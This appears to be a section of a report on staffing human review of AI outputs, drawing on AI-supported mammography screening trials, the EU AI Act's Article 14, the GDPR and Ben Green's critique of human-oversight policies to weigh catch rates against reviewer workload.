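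One extra round of hiring won't help for long if the volume keeps growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the reviewer time each one needs and C the total reviewer time available. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the overload by ln 2/ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload.

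Naito derives the figures from assumed growth rates and describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The paper is mainly about institutions that can't control how much they receive. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. A company that reviews its own model's outputs is in an easier position because it decides how many to produce.

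### AI-supported breast screening

The best published figures on using AI to divide reviewers' time come from breast screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, and nearly all the others had a single reader.

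*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women and 119 radiologists in Germany. Two radiologists read every examination, and they could choose to use AI software that tagged more than half of the examinations "normal". If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert prompting a second look.

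For *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), de Vries, Lip and colleagues ran an AI alongside the usual two readers for 10,889 women in Scotland. Radiologists looked again when the AI flagged a woman for further tests and the readers had not. The researchers assessed this live workflow and 16 others that relied at least partly on simulation. Their main plan keeps the extra review and replaces the second reader with the AI when its result matches the first reader's decision that a woman needs no further tests.

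| Study | Human readings | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with / without AI | Women called back, with / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernström and colleagues | 44% fewer | 6.4 / 5.0 | 2.1% / 1.9% |
| Eisemann and colleagues | Still two per woman | 6.7 / 5.7 | 3.7% / 3.8% |
| de Vries and colleagues, main plan (partly simulated) | Up to 31% fewer | 10.7 / 9.7 | 0.8% fewer |

The Swedish result is the strongest because the trial was randomised and the radiologists worked with fewer readings. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and false alarms barely changed (772 and 765). But the AI group differed in several ways at once. The trial changed who read what, and the radiologists also saw the risk scores and could switch on marks around suspicious areas after reading the image. The trial counted readings but didn't time them, so it can't show whether the radiologists used the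 saved time to look longer.

Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores to make deliberate use of the low-prevalence effect. They wanted radiologists who knew how common cancer was at each score to raise fewer false alarms among low-risk women and miss fewer cancers among high-risk ones. This depends on the accuracy of the scores, because a radiologist who expects to find nothing may overlook a cancer that the AI has scored as low-risk.

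The radiologists often disagreed with the AI. They were told to call back women it ranked in the highest-risk 1.2% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. The disagreement rate doesn't prove that they rejected the right cases, but follow-up gives some reassurance.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted the cancers that appeared after a clear result, either before the next screening or within two years. Counting these cancers serves the same purpose as checking a sample of the items a review queue drops. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance. Screening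 caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The rates of later cancers amount to about 82 cases with AI and 93 without it, a difference of 11, while screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have done harm, and all of them raise the calculated catch rate. The catch rate in a queue of AI outputs can also rise because reviewers have started flagging trivial flaws.

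### Time spent on items marked normal

The German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds on those without a tag and 99 seconds on those that triggered an alert. The software also offered a list of only those tagged "normal", so that radiologists could read them quickly one after another.

Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the AI tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, there would have been 56.7% fewer readings, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. The saving in reading time would have been smaller, a little under half, because examinations tagged as normal took an average of 39 seconds to read, compared with 67 for the rest.

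The 20 cancers are also a minimum. The radiologists were looking quickly at images they had just learned were probably normal, so they could easily have missed some. Longer follow-up will show how many others there were. An organisation that wants to know what its filter drops can avoid this uncertainty by giving reviewers the sampled items unmarked, with the full time to review each one.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the German figures. The radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some used it mainly for examinations it had already tagged normal. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but that guards against bias less well than random assignment. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the software.

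The alerts seem to have been useful. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their decision in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Because the alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged the examination normal, it could not influence the first decision, and it added no time to the other 99% of examinations.

In Scotland, the extra review covered 1,345 women and found 11 cancers in women whom two readers had cleared. About 63% of these reviews took 30 seconds or less. One reviewer would have spent roughly an hour per additional cancer, based on the midpoints of the time bands that de Vries and colleagues report. The reviewers called back 0.8% of the women whose cases took up to 30 seconds and 31% of those whose cases took two to five minutes. They probably spent longer on cases that looked worrying, so the difference doesn't show that more time would have changed the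 quick decisions.

The simulations assume that readers perform equally well whatever their workload, as de Vries and colleagues acknowledge. For a planner, this is the most doubtful assumption. If an AI takes over most of the second readings, the remaining ones contain a larger share of cancers, and readers have more time for each. Both changes could improve their performance, but the hospital might instead use the time saved to reduce staff or give readers other tasks. Only a live trial of the chosen plan can show how performance changes.

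Results from one arrangement don't necessarily apply to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined three prospective studies and found a detection rate 13% higher with AI (95% confidence interval: 17% lower to 55% higher). It advises against using that average because the studies addressed different questions. In one, the AI replaced a radiologist, and in the other two it supported radiologists.

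### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, credit decisions and policing. Article 14, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

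The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, and at 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety laws. According to the National Law Review, the rules for the Annex III uses had been due to start on 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August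 2030.

Article 14 sets no minimum time per case, maximum workload or catch rate. A provider could build a good override button and explain automation bias in the manual, and the customer could still give reviewers 14 seconds per item. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law's focus on providers because the design and the context in which people work also cause automation bias. It also suggests that a duty to make people aware of a bias would be hard to enforce. Regulators could still argue that a 14-second review is not the effective oversight that the article requires. The European Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying these requirements, which could address workload.

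The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. European regulators interpret this to mean that human involvement must be meaningful, so a reviewer who routinely signs off the machine's decisions doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change them. *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, warns that companies can set up human review departments to avoid the GDPR's protections instead of reconsidering a risky technology. How well the law prevents this depends on whether regulators examine what the reviewers do.

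This requirement can conflict with the most efficient plan for catching flaws. If the 10,000 daily outputs were decisions about welfare payments, the filtered queue would catch more mistakes, but no person would look at 8,000 of them. The GDPR protects each person affected, so catching more mistakes overall doesn't make up for an individual's missing review. One solution is to send every refusal to a reviewer and use the filter only for approvals, which seldom harm the applicant. The organisation would have to plan for enough staff to review every refusal.

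### Whether oversight rules legitimise weak review

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies then create "a false sense of security" about faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes a further reason from the Financial Times: overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

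In the example queue, a rule that requires only that a person review each output could favour the weaker plan. An organisation that gives each output 14.4 seconds can truthfully say that a person checks everything, but it misses 60 of 100 flaws. With the filter, it misses only 32 or 33, but has to admit that nobody looks at most of the outputs.

The United States may soon repeat the problem. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a person in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI, in both White House policy and new state laws.

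Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. The Swedish radiologists rejected most of the AI's strongest warnings and found more cancers without raising more false alarms. But they were specialists using a well-tested AI, and a benefits officer with 1,000 cases and a quota may do far worse. This difference is a reason to test each review process before relying on it, as Green also recommends. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's plan and approve or reject it before the agency could start.

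One objection is that few agencies could run a trial like the Swedish one, which enrolled women for 20 months and then followed them for two years. Software also changes before such a trial can finish. During the German study, the company updated its product ten times and replaced the AI models three times.

A smaller test can still rule out the worst plans. Before a launch, an agency could measure the catch rate with 100 planted errors and recheck some of the sound items for false alarms. If reviewers caught 40 of the 100, the true rate would probably lie between 30% and 50%, which is enough to reject a plan that requires them to catch 80%. The agency can't tell from this test whether the system will make the same kinds of errors as the planted ones, so it has to continue testing after the launch with a random sample of real cases.

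The test also has to use the real form and quota, and the expected number of cases. Passing it with 72 seconds per item doesn't show what reviewers would catch in 36. An approval could therefore state the highest daily volume it covers and require a new test before the agency exceeds it.
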